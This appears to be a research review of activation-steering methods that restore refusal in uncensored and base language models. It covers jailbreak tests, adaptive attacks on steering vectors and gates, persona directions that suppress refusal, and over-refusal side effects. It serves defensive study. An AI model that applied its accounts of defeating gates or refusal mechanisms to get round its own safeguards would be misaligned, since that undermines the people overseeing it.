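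Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B along each direction and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Without steering, the models had answered half of the harmful prompts. At high strength, every direction derived from harmful requests made both models refuse at least 99% of the harmful prompts, including nearly all of those they had previously answered. A direction derived from hate speech, for example, also made the models refuse other kinds of harmful request. The same steering made them refuse at least 98% of the harmless prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions act selectively on harmful ones.

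*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* examined how many directions it takes to control refusal. The researchers built sets of one, two, three and five directions and tested whether larger sets gave better control. Adding a set had to cause refusal, erasing it had to stop refusal, and only coherent answers counted. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and more directions added little. But even five directions did not reliably control refusals in general, which the researchers produced by telling a model to decline harmless questions.

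The second result may matter for repairs that use written openings, because their directions also come from refusals of harmless instructions. Still, the clearest failure was in erasing refusal, which a repair doesn't need to do. Lee and colleagues added refusal with a single vector per layer and got refusal rates above 90%. The study behind the second result tested adding directions on only 50 harmless questions, so it doesn't show which harmful requests one direction would miss.

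Both studies used only safety-trained models. Safety training might be what makes many kinds of harmful request trigger refusal through the same internal mechanism. A base model could have a usable mechanism for refusing violent requests, since people often condemn violence in ordinary text, but none for refusing malware requests. Evaluators should therefore report a repaired model's refusal rate for each category of harm, because a high average could hide a category in which the repair does nothing.

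### Requests in other languages

Safety training can also be less effective in some languages than in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that steered LLaVA, translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 other languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 25.0% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba.

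The team measured refusal directions in English, German and Thai and added each one while the models responded to harmful requests in every language tested. Compliance fell close to zero in most languages, whichever language the direction came from. Yoruba was the main exception. In Gemma 2 9B, the English direction cut compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, while compliance in most other languages fell to 0%.

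These models had all had safety training, but their behaviour in Yoruba is perhaps the closest this experiment comes to showing how a model without it would behave. Steering still helped in Yoruba, though less. The comparison is imperfect because the models may also understand Yoruba poorly, and a request that a model doesn't understand may not activate the later layers in the usual way. The test also used only harmful prompts, so much of the refusal behind the near-zero rates could be indiscriminate.

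The directions for different languages were nearly parallel, which explains why they transferred. But harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters in the other languages than in English. This suggests that in a gated repair, the refusal vector will transfer to a new language better than the gate. An experimenter who expects requests in Thai should include Thai prompts when setting the gate's boundary, even if the refusal vector comes from English.

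### Why steering backfires on some requests

A steering vector is an average, and one that works on average can still be wrong for a particular request. Daniel Tan and colleagues studied the reliability of steering vectors in 2024, and *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) later compared vectors from seven types of prompt. Every type moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. No type was clearly the best, although their vectors often pointed in different directions.

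Suppose an experimenter subtracts the activations for complying from those for refusing on three requests and gets (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). The average is (3, 0), and adding it moves all three requests towards refusal. If the differences are instead (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0). Refusing the second request would require a lower first number, so adding the average moves that request away from refusal.

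Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual activation differences point in similar directions and the activations for the two behaviours are well separated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured this agreement in direction by comparing 250 individual differences with their average. Across 36 datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering backfired.

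An experimenter can run this check before steering the model, but it requires matched pairs. Written openings provide such pairs, while a plain contrast between harmful and harmless prompts does not. High agreement among the original prompts also doesn't guarantee that steering will work on unfamiliar ones, which may need a different steering vector.

An overall refusal rate can hide requests that the model refused before steering but answers afterward. If a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests before steering and 80 after, steering may have added 30 refusals and removed none, or added 40 and removed 10. Experimenters can find the removed refusals only by comparing the model's responses to each request before and after steering. This matters most for base models, because some already refuse about half of harmful requests and steering could remove some of those refusals.

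### Conversations and agents

Each result above comes from sending a model one request and scoring one answer. A good score on single requests is weak evidence that the repair would work in a long conversation or in an agent, which uses tools such as a browser over many steps.

The gate is the more obvious weak point. Lee and colleagues' method checks only the prompt, so if an agent later opened a web page containing a harmful instruction, steering would stay off unless the software ran the check again on the new text. Repeating the check may not be enough, because the researchers set the gate's boundary using short prompts. They warn that averaging activations over all the tokens of longer prompts could introduce length-related biases. One harmful sentence in a conversation of several thousand words might barely change the average.

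The refusal vector could also behave differently in an agent, which writes commands as well as messages to the user. Steering the agent towards words of apology might make it apologise and then issue the harmful command anyway, or might corrupt the format of a harmless command. A test of a repaired agent should therefore record the commands it issues and their effects, as well as what it tells the user.

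## Testing the repaired model against jailbreaks

After the ROSI weight edit, the uncensored model Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B refused 100% of direct harmful requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested the edited model on DAN ("do anything now"), a collection of role-play jailbreaks. The edit reduced their success rate only from 90.3% to 82.3%. A repair needs a separate test against jailbreaks because a model that refuses every direct harmful request can still comply with most disguised ones.

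### Four uncensored models after the weight edit

The researchers tested all four Dolphin models on DAN and three other prompt collections. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests, WildGuardTest contains disguised and plain requests, and WildJailbreak's harmful prompts are all disguised. The table gives attack success rates before and after the edit, which used directions measured under the elicitation prompt.

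| Dolphin 3.0 model | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, disguised | WildGuardTest, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% → 65.7% | 62.8% → 51.9% | 42.4% → 38.3% | 56.8% → 30.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.3% → 44.0% | 52.8% → 20.9% | 37.7% → 27.3% | 28.4% → 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% → 82.3% | 54.7% → 47.2% | 34.7% → 29.4% | 20.6% → 14.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 80.7% → 64.3% | 43.8% → 28.4% | 27.3% → 16.9% | 11.7% → 2.7% |

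On WildJailbreak, attack success fell from 98.5% to 88.9% for the 1B model and from 87.5% to 63.2% for the 24B model. (Three different models starting at exactly 90.3% on DAN is odd. It may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, some of the reductions are wrong too.)

The edit lowered every attack success rate in the table, but DAN still worked at least 44% of the time on every model. Improvement on direct requests did not predict improvement on jailbreaks. Harm refusal rose by 34 points on the 8B model, but DAN's success rate fell by only 8. On the 1B model, harm refusal rose by 22 points and DAN's success rate fell by 25.

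Disguise can't be the only reason for the 8B model's failures, because 14.3% of WildGuardTest's plain requests also succeeded. The model therefore doesn't refuse everything when asked directly. The 100% figure came from different requests and a different judge.

The results for directions measured without the elicitation prompt show the same thing. In the 3B model, the edit with such a direction lowered the harm refusal rate, but it also lowered attack success on DAN from 90.3% to 52.7% and on WildGuardTest's plain requests from 28.4% to 18.4%. The model can't have become both more and less willing to answer plain harmful requests in general, so the choice of requests or judge must account for some of the difference. In the 8B model, the direction measured without the prompt did slightly better in all four columns than the one measured with it. The elicitation prompt had raised that model's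 direct refusals to 100% without adding any resistance to jailbreaks.

### Almost no successes with a gated vector

Wang and colleagues got a very different result with their three specialist models. They combined 10 jailbreak templates, including role play, claims of special privileges, attempts to shift the model's attention and machine-generated text, with 50 AdvBench instructions that they had not used to measure their vectors. Steering lowered attack success from 48.2% to 0.2% in finance, from 21.4% to 0.0% in medicine and from 42.2% to 0.0% in mathematics, leaving one success in 1,500 attempts across the three models.

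The attempts weren't independent, though, since each template appeared 50 times per model. The result shows that none of the 10 templates reliably defeats the repair. If the 10 were a random sample of the templates an attacker might use, up to about a quarter of those templates could still defeat it. At that rate, a random sample of 10 would include none of the successful templates about one time in 20.

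The templates were also not very effective on the unrepaired medical model, which gave harmful answers to 31.6% of direct requests but only 21.4% of the jailbreaks. The templates therefore seem to have made harmful answers less likely. Jailbreaks are designed to get round refusals, and when a model seldom refuses, the extra text may just make the request harder to interpret. DAN was far more effective on the Dolphin models, succeeding 80% to 90% of the time.

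### What could explain the gap

The two experiments differed in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Abu Shairah and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Uncensored assistants | Specialist models tuned from a base model |
| Form of the repair | Permanent weight edit, active on every prompt | Vector added only when a gate opens |
| Source of the direction | The model's own activations under an elicitation prompt | An aligned sibling, Llama 2 7B Chat |
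| Strength | Not reported | 4 at each of 12 layers |
| Attacks | Four public collections | 10 templates with 50 instructions each |
| Judge | WildGuard | GPT-3.5 |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens |

The choice of judge probably explains little of the gap. Both judges found plenty of harmful answers before the repairs, so neither labelled everything safe. GPT-3.5 might have mistaken steered answers that open with an apology for safe ones, since the 120 answers used to check it came from Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and the specialist models, apparently without steering. But it would have had to misjudge hundreds of answers to explain the gap. The shorter limit on answer length could also hide some successful jailbreaks, because an answer that starts by setting a scene or apologising might be cut off before it turns harmful. But the unsteered models had the same limit and still produced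 many harmful answers.

The attacks and the strength of the push are more likely explanations. DAN may be harder to resist than the 10 templates. The gate also protects harmless requests, so the experimenter can use a stronger push than in an edit that acts on every prompt. At the same strength, the gate can't make a model refuse a jailbreak that the push would fail to stop without it.

The source of the direction may also matter. Measuring the direction with the elicitation prompt rather than without it lowered attack success on DAN by 23 points in the 1B model and 20 points in the 24B model. It made almost no difference in the 8B model, where the gap most needs explaining. But both of that model's directions came from its own activations, so a direction from a sibling model might still work better.

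An easy first experiment would swap the attacks, running the 500 templated prompts on the edited Dolphin models and DAN on the steered specialist models. If the edited 8B model resisted the templates and the steered finance model failed on DAN, the difference in attacks would explain most of the gap.

If not, the next step would be to apply both methods to one model with both kinds of direction. Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B would suit this, since Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shares its base model and hidden size. The four repaired versions should face the same attacks, judge and answer limit, with each steering strength tuned so that all four answer the same share of harmless requests. Comparing directions within each method would show the effect of the direction's source, and comparing methods with the same direction would show what the gate contributes.

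### When the disguise keeps the gate closed

A gated repair does nothing if the gate doesn't detect the jailbreak as harmful. *JBShield* (2025), which studied five chat models and nine kinds of jailbreak, provides evidence that disguised requests usually still register as harmful. The researchers took the main direction of difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts and found the words it would make more likely. In Mistral 7B Instruct, several kinds of jailbreak gave words such as "caution" and "warning", as plain harmful prompts did. When the researchers compared jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts, the differences gave words such as "sure" and "yes" for some attacks, and "character" and "persona" for one that uses role play. They conclude that a jailbreak usually leaves the harm signal in place and adds another signal that overrides it.

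This favors gates, with exceptions. Comparing jailbreaks collected from the web with harmless prompts produced the words "understood" and "received", but no words of warning. The team's detector, which looks for both signals, was right about 95% of the time on average, but only after calibration on 30 examples of the same attack. When the team calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another, accuracy in Mistral mostly stayed above 84%. For an attack that only hints at its request, accuracy fell to about 75% and the F1 score to below 0.2.

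A gate can also open for harmless prompts. When the researchers replaced the harmful content in 850 role-play jailbreaks with something harmless, the harm detector still flagged 81% of the prompts in Mistral 7B and in Vicuna 13B, but only 3% in Llama 2 7B Chat and 7% in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In Mistral and Vicuna 13B, the detector was apparently responding to the role-play rather than to harmful content.

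The same thing could have helped the specialist models. Their gate's harmless examples were short questions from TruthfulQA, which look nothing like a long set of role-play instructions, so the gate might open on almost any long role-play prompt. Such a gate would stop jailbreaks very well, but it would also make the model refuse someone who wanted help with dialogue for a play. Putting the same 10 templates around 50 harmless requests and counting how often the gate opens would test this.

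### When the push is too weak

A repair without a gate can fail when a jailbreak moves the model further from refusing than the repair moves it back. Suppose a model refuses when its readiness to refuse is above 2. A plain harmful request gives a readiness of 1.5, a harmless request gives 0, and a harmful request disguised as role play gives −1.

| Request | No push | Push of 1 on every prompt | Push of 4 on every prompt | Push of 4 with a gate that recognises harm |
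|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1.5, answers | 2.5, refuses | 5.5, refuses | 5.5, refuses |
| Harmless | 0, answers | 1, answers | 4, refuses | 0, answers |
| Harmful role play | −1, answers | 0, answers | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |

In the example, a push of 1 gives a perfect score on plain harmful requests and on harmless ones, but doesn't protect against role play. Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B shows roughly this pattern. No constant push would fix the example, because any push strong enough to stop the role play also stops the harmless request. To check whether a real model has this problem, an experimenter can raise the strength in steps and record both DAN successes and refusals of harmless requests at each step. If the model starts refusing harmless requests before it resists DAN, a stronger edit won't help.

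*JBShield* offers an alternative to stronger steering. When its detector finds a jailbreak, it adds the harm direction and subtracts the direction that distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It sets the strength for each direction to the average difference along it between the two groups of prompts it separates, so no search is needed. Across the five models, average attack success fell from 61% to under 3%. Mistral was the hardest to protect. Its attack success rate fell from 77% to 10%, and 24% of the jailbreaks collected from the web still worked on it.

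The researchers also tested each half of the method alone. On Mistral, an automated role-play attack succeeded 56% of the time when they only added the harm direction, 68% when they only subtracted the jailbreak direction, and 0% when they did both. Each figure comes from 50 prompts. On the two Llama models, either half alone was nearly enough to stop the attack. Most repairs only add a direction, which was not enough on Mistral. All five models tested were chat models that could already refuse, so adding the harm direction may achieve less in an unsafe model. A repair could instead add a refusal direction from a sibling model and subtract the jailbreak direction, but the experimenter would need examples of jailbreaks to measure it.

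### When a persona suppresses refusal in later layers

The push might also be strong enough at the layer where it is added but lose its effect in later layers. Zhong and Li (2026) tested this in two safety-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They measured a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting system prompts that told the model to be an open, unrestricted expert with prompts that told it to be evasive and withhold information. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the model answered 313 harmful requests, and tried several ways to restore refusal.

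| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, with refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona, then erased at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona, then erased at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
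| Persona, with a random direction erased at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Adding the refusal vector after the persona restored much of the original behaviour, but adding it before the persona had almost no effect in Llama and made Qwen refuse less. The persona and refusal directions had cosine similarities of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona wasn't simply cancelling the refusal vector. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona stops later layers from expressing it.

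Erasing the persona at layer 20 removed what the researchers had just added at that layer, so the recovery to 96.8% was almost guaranteed. Erasing it at layer 22 is a better test because two layers had already processed it by then.

The failure of early refusal is also hard to interpret. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.8% of Llama's answers in that condition as harmful. But a GPT-4o judge that looked for useful harmful detail gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3, and a third judge also scored them near zero. The model had stopped refusing, but it doesn't seem to have given useful help with the harmful requests. Perhaps the two added vectors together damaged the text, and Zhong and Li suggest that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure.

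Even the late additions worked less well than their refusal rates suggest. With refusal added at layers 22 and 24, Llama Guard 3 flagged 53.7% of Llama's answers as unsafe, yet only 24.6% were harmful and contained no refusal phrase. So at least 29% contained a refusal phrase and were still flagged. Either the model apologised and then answered, or Llama Guard was wrong about many refusals.

The finding is a reason to test repairs at later layers, but it doesn't explain the Dolphin results. The persona in these experiments came from steering at one layer, whereas a role-play prompt is present from the start and could affect refusal at any layer, including before the model has formed a refusal. The finding also doesn't explain the gap between the two repairs, since both steer in later layers too.

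An experimenter could look for late suppression directly by measuring how far the activations extend along the refusal direction at each layer, both for plain requests and for the same requests inside a role-play jailbreak. If the jailbreak lowers the measurement from the middle layers onward, adding more of the direction there may work. If the measurements are similar until the last third of the model and then diverge, the experimenter should add the direction later or erase the persona.

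### Attackers who adapt to the repair

In both repair experiments, neither team let an attacker change the prompts after seeing how the repaired model responded. Fixed attacks like these are easy to repeat and good for comparing repairs, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks.

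Adaptive attackers can differ greatly in how much they know about the model. In the tests of *Steering Externalities* (2026), the attacker can only send prompts to the steered model and read its answers, and the vector stays fixed. The paper steers for compliance or formatting, not safety, but the test design would suit a repaired model that a company serves from its own computers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and its jailbreak detector, and who optimises the prompt to fool both. A simple gate may be especially vulnerable to this attack, because the attacker only has to move one number across a known threshold.

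There seems to be no published test of either kind on a steered base or uncensored model. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) reports the closest experiment, on models that accept images. Its method, ASTRA, measures a direction associated with successful image-based jailbreaks and subtracts it from the activations in proportion to how far they extend that way. The attacker makes small changes to an image to make the model answer a harmful request. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the weights, the steering vector and its strength, and made new images against the steered model. The ranges in the table cover four limits on how much the attacker could alter the image.

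| Model | Attack success without steering | Steering, fixed images | Steering, adaptive images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 45% to 54% | 9% to 15% | 14% to 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67% to 76% | 5% to 18% | 58% to 69% |

The researchers describe the protection as robust in most cases. This is fair for MiniGPT-4, but in Qwen2-VL the adaptive attacker regained most of the success rate that steering had removed. Tests with fixed images alone would have made the two models look about equally well protected. For LLaVA 1.5, adaptive attacks succeeded 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 52% to 56% without steering. LLaVA is the most relevant of the three because its developers gave it no safety training of their own, and steering with a sibling model's refusal vector had made it refuse all 100 requests in a fixed test. The methods and requests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but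 they are a reason to doubt that it would still refuse every request if an attacker knew the vector. Images also give an attacker finer control than text does, so a text-only repair might hold up better.

The results for text look more encouraging. *JBShield* tested three adaptive attacks, designed to weaken the harm signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal, on each of its five models. The highest success rate was 18%, and 10 of the 15 combinations of attack and model never succeeded. But these attacks may have been weak. In the paper's main test, an optimised attack aimed at the protected Mistral model succeeded 36% of the time without being adapted to the defence. The version adapted to defeat it succeeded only 14% of the time. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the unadapted attack, so 14% can't be the most that an adaptive attacker could achieve.

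An attacker may also be able to offset a steering vector with text alone. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) found that added text could partly reproduce the effect of a vector that suppresses refusal, though much less closely than it reproduced the effect of a vector that makes the model answer in German.

An adaptive test of a repaired model should set the steering direction, strength and gate in advance, give the attacker a stated number of attempts, and run the same attack on the unrepaired model and on the aligned sibling. The tester should report results separately for attackers who see only the answers and attackers who know how the repair works. These results don't apply to anyone who has the original weights, because they can run the model without the steering vector.

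## Side effects on harmless requests and general ability

A repair can make a model decline harmless requests, lose knowledge or reasoning ability, or write repetitive or incoherent text. Each of these side effects needs its own test, because a model can have one without the others.

Many steering papers check ordinary ability with multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of four-option questions on school and professional subjects. These benchmarks can easily miss over-refusal, since exam questions rarely sound dangerous. A common scoring method also compares the probabilities the model gives the four answer letters, so the model cannot refuse. The benchmarks can also miss incoherence, because each answer is one letter and repetition takes many tokens to show.

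The ROSI weight edit can affect a model's willingness to answer harmless requests and its general ability differently. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that the edit lowered the share of harmless instructions that the safety-trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered from 98.6% to 91.4%, while its MMLU score fell by half a point. After an edit using a direction measured without the elicitation prompt, Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.2 1B answered all 512 harmless instructions, but its MMLU score fell from 35.3% to 30.1%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost about half its margin over chance.

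### Refusing ordinary requests

Constant steering produces the most over-refusal. Lee and colleagues found that adding the refusal vector to every prompt made seven models refuse between 46.0% and 98.6% of ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. With a gate, the models refused between 1.8% and 6.8%. The table gives refusal rates for four of the seven models.

| Model | Prompts | No steering | Constant steering | Gated steering |
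|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | Harmful | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% |
| | Harmless | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 Chat | Harmful | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| | Harmless | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr | Harmful | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| | Harmless | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | Harmful | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| | Harmless | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

The tradeoff was worst for the largest model. Constant steering raised its refusal rate by less than 4 points on harmful prompts and almost 78 points on harmless ones. The model also refused fewer harmful prompts under constant steering than with the gate. Since a gate can only withhold the vector, the vector must have turned some refusals of harmful prompts into something else, perhaps text too damaged for the refusal detector to recognise.

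Gated steering still raised Zephyr's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.2% to 6.8%. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 harmless requests a day would refuse about 680 of them instead of 20.

Counting refusals also doesn't measure the quality of the remaining answers. In one published example, the gated Qwen 1.8B model lists the European Union as one of two countries that use the euro. The model would presumably have made this mistake without steering, since a closed gate leaves the activations unchanged, but a refusal count would also miss errors caused by steering.

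### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Before the ROSI edit, the four Dolphin models answered all of the harmless instructions. After the edit with an elicitation prompt, they answered between 99.4% and 100%, so the worst result was about three new refusals in 512.

This result is good, but the test was easy, because the instructions came from Alpaca, where typical requests are to explain dark matter or list the world's religions. Suppose again that a model refuses when its readiness to refuse is above 2, and that an ordinary harmless request starts at 0. Steering that adds 1 leaves that request well short of refusal. But a harmless request that sounds dangerous might start at 1.2, and the same steering would raise it to 2.2, so the model would refuse it.

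Several test collections consist of such borderline requests. XSTest includes a question about where to buy a can of Coke, which a model could take to be about cocaine. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, tested safety-trained models on two others, PHTest and the hard part of OR-Bench. Before any steering, its versions of Gemma 2B, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B answered 63% to 84% of the PHTest prompts and 35% to 52% of the OR-Bench prompts. Abu Shairah and colleagues' unedited models of the same families and sizes answered at least 99.4% of Alpaca instructions. The exact versions may differ, but that alone can hardly explain such a large gap.

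In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models on a mixture of 16,000 Alpaca prompts and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset. The refusal rate on 250 harmless XSTest prompts rose from between 0.4% and 17.2% in the base models to between 36.0% and 62.4% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because the training included thousands of Alpaca instructions, an Alpaca test would probably have revealed few problems.

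The 99.4% figure is therefore good evidence that the edit spares everyday requests, but very weak evidence that it spares borderline ones, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons. The same applies to Lee and colleagues' gated results, because the gate's harmless examples and the harmless test prompts both came from Alpaca. A test on borderline requests would be easy to interpret, since an uncensored model should refuse almost none of them before the repair, and the repair would therefore cause nearly every refusal afterwards. The tester should still read the prompts first, because people disagree about whether some borderline requests are harmless.

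The measured over-refusal rate also depends on the judge. A judge of harm such as Llama Guard 3 correctly labels a polite refusal "safe", so it can't be used to count over-refusals. On one of Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma models, matching refusal phrases gave an over-refusal rate of 36.0%, while Llama Guard 3 gave 0.0%. Phrase matching can miss refusals from base models, which often refuse in unusual words.

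### Knowledge and reasoning

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested the edited Dolphin models on six benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (plausible continuations), BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong). With directions measured under the elicitation prompt, no model's score fell by more than 0.6 points on any benchmark. The only changes larger than one point were two gains on TruthfulQA.

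Those gains may come from a push towards cautious options rather than from greater truthfulness. The damaged 1B model also gained 3.3 points on TruthfulQA while its scores on the other five tests fell. The 24B model's two ARC scores are also uninformative, because they had almost no room to fall. They were 26.6% and 22.1% before the edit, close to what guessing would give. Something probably went wrong with the format of those tests, since the same model scored 72.5% on MMLU.

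The damage to the 1B model seems to depend on the direction, since using one measured with the elicitation prompt changed its MMLU score by only 0.3 points. The other three Dolphin models kept their scores even with directions measured without the prompt. Two of them still became less willing to refuse, so intact benchmark scores don't show that a direction is good.

The gated method that Wang and colleagues used on their specialist models left accuracy in the models' own fields unchanged to one decimal place, at 92.9% in finance, 42.7% in medicine and 39.0% in mathematics. This is what one would expect if the gate stayed closed.

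The result therefore doesn't show how the vector affects an answer once the gate opens. The tasks were also easy for the gate to recognise as harmless, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, answering medical exam questions and solving school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues describe the tasks as "clearly harmless" and give this as the reason the model didn't wrongly refuse. A closer test would separately score the questions most likely to open the gate, such as the pharmacology questions in a medical exam.

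### When accuracy falls below guessing

Nguyen and colleagues found much larger losses when they steered their fine-tuned models. They trained three versions of each model: one with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one on examples that reason about safety before answering, and one with preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. All three had therefore received some safety training, unlike the models this repair is meant for. They steered with the difference in means over 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, added without a gate, and measured accuracy on 200 MMLU questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

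| Strength | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The same treatment hardly affected Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers steered the supervised fine-tuned model at the layers where the refusal direction was most prominent, its accuracy stayed between 52.5% and 54.0% at every steering strength from 0 to 20.

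They attribute the difference to overlap between a model's representations of safety and of knowledge. Suppose a later layer retrieves a fact using only the first number in the activation. If the refusal direction is (0, 1), adding five times that direction doesn't change the first number. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), adding five times that direction increases the first number by 3, and the layer may retrieve the wrong fact or none. On this account, steering Llama disturbs the input to its MLPs, which the model also uses to recall facts.

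This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate overlap as the cause. Lost knowledge alone can't explain an accuracy of 0%, because a model picking letters at random would get about 50 of the 200 questions right. The steered Llama must have stopped giving usable answers, either by refusing or by producing broken text. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the collapse as a loss of coherence. A tester can separate these outcomes by counting the refusals and the responses with no valid letter, then measuring accuracy on the remaining questions.

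Another possible cause is the size of the push relative to the model's activations. The researchers used the same scale of strengths for each model, so a strength of 5 could be a large push in Llama, if its activations are shorter, and a small one in Gemma. The safety results fit this, since a strength of 20 lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on the supervised Gemma model only from 43.2% to 35.2%.

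Abu Shairah and colleagues' results also suggest that refusal and general ability don't unavoidably overlap in Llama. Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B has the same base model, and the ROSI edit raised its harm refusal rate to 100% while its MMLU score went from 59.0% to 58.9%. ROSI differs from steering in many ways, but evidently this family of models can be pushed towards refusal without a large drop in MMLU score. If a random vector of the same length also reduced accuracy to zero, the cause would be the size of the push rather than overlap.

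### Text that repeats itself or breaks down

Damaged text can make a repair look better than it is. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a single attention head in one of their Llama models, the model responded to a request for malicious code by repeating the word "I". They warn that scoring by phrase matching may count such output as a refusal. Similarly, in Goyal and Daumé's results, one trained vector lowered Qwen 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and severely damaged its fluency, but raised the model's safety score on direct harmful requests from 88% to 93%.

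The most direct study of coherence tested honesty and compassion, not refusal. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used system prompts to make two safety-trained models dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the desired trait and, separately, for coherence, which covered fluency, structure and grammar. The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its level in the well-behaved, unsteered model.

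This rule is sensible for a safety repair too, but it has two limits. An average can hide a few ruined answers, since a model that writes perfectly nine times out of ten and produces gibberish once would still score 90%. Steering can also make answers less useful while leaving them coherent. At the settings chosen with this rule for Llama 3.3 70B, constant steering still lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

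Longer conversations revealed another problem that would not show up in single answers. Herbster and colleagues had the steered model talk to an unsteered copy of itself for five turns about honesty or ten turns about an emotional difficulty. They counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn and how many four-word sequences recurred. Repetition grew even without steering, but it grew most under constant steering. In the ten-turn conversations, coherence also declined from turn to turn.

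The researchers' alternatives steer only some tokens. For each token, they measure the projection ρ of the activation on the steering direction and compare it with a boundary m. If ρ is below m, one method moves the activation to

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. With α = 1, this reflects the activation across the boundary. If m is 4, a token at 1 moves to 7, a token at 3.8 moves to 4.2, and a token at 6 stays where it is. Constant steering with a push of 5 would move the same three tokens to 6, 8.8 and 11, including the one that needed no correction. The reflecting method preserved general ability best and produced the least repetition.

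Correcting every token on the wrong side of the boundary makes sense for honesty, because a model should always be honest, but the method would need a change to work for refusal. A model should refuse only some requests, and most tokens in an ordinary answer to a harmless request should be on the non-refusing side. The method would push all of those tokens across the boundary, so a version for refusal would first need to check that the request is harmful. Herbster and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when another of their methods lowered Llama's general ability, because the activations for neutral text fell near or below the honesty boundary.

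### Correcting over-refusal can reopen jailbreaks

If a repaired model refuses too much, someone might steer it back a little. Goyal and Daumé tested this kind of correction on four safety-trained models, measuring whether it preserved general ability, refusal of direct harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests preceded by a jailbreak. The table shows results for steering with a difference in means. To protect refusal of harmful requests, they included examples of it when computing the difference.

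| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | MMLU accuracy | Safe on direct requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 43% → 58% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 52% → 86% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 64% → 95% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 35% → 54% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The models answered many more harmless requests and remained fairly safe on direct harmful ones, but their resistance to jailbreaks fell by 15 to 28 points. Another method measured one direction for false refusals and one for justified refusals, then removed from the first its component along the second. Llama 8B's safety on jailbreaks still fell by 25 points. A correction orthogonal to the refusal direction can evidently still affect other mechanisms that help a model resist jailbreaks.

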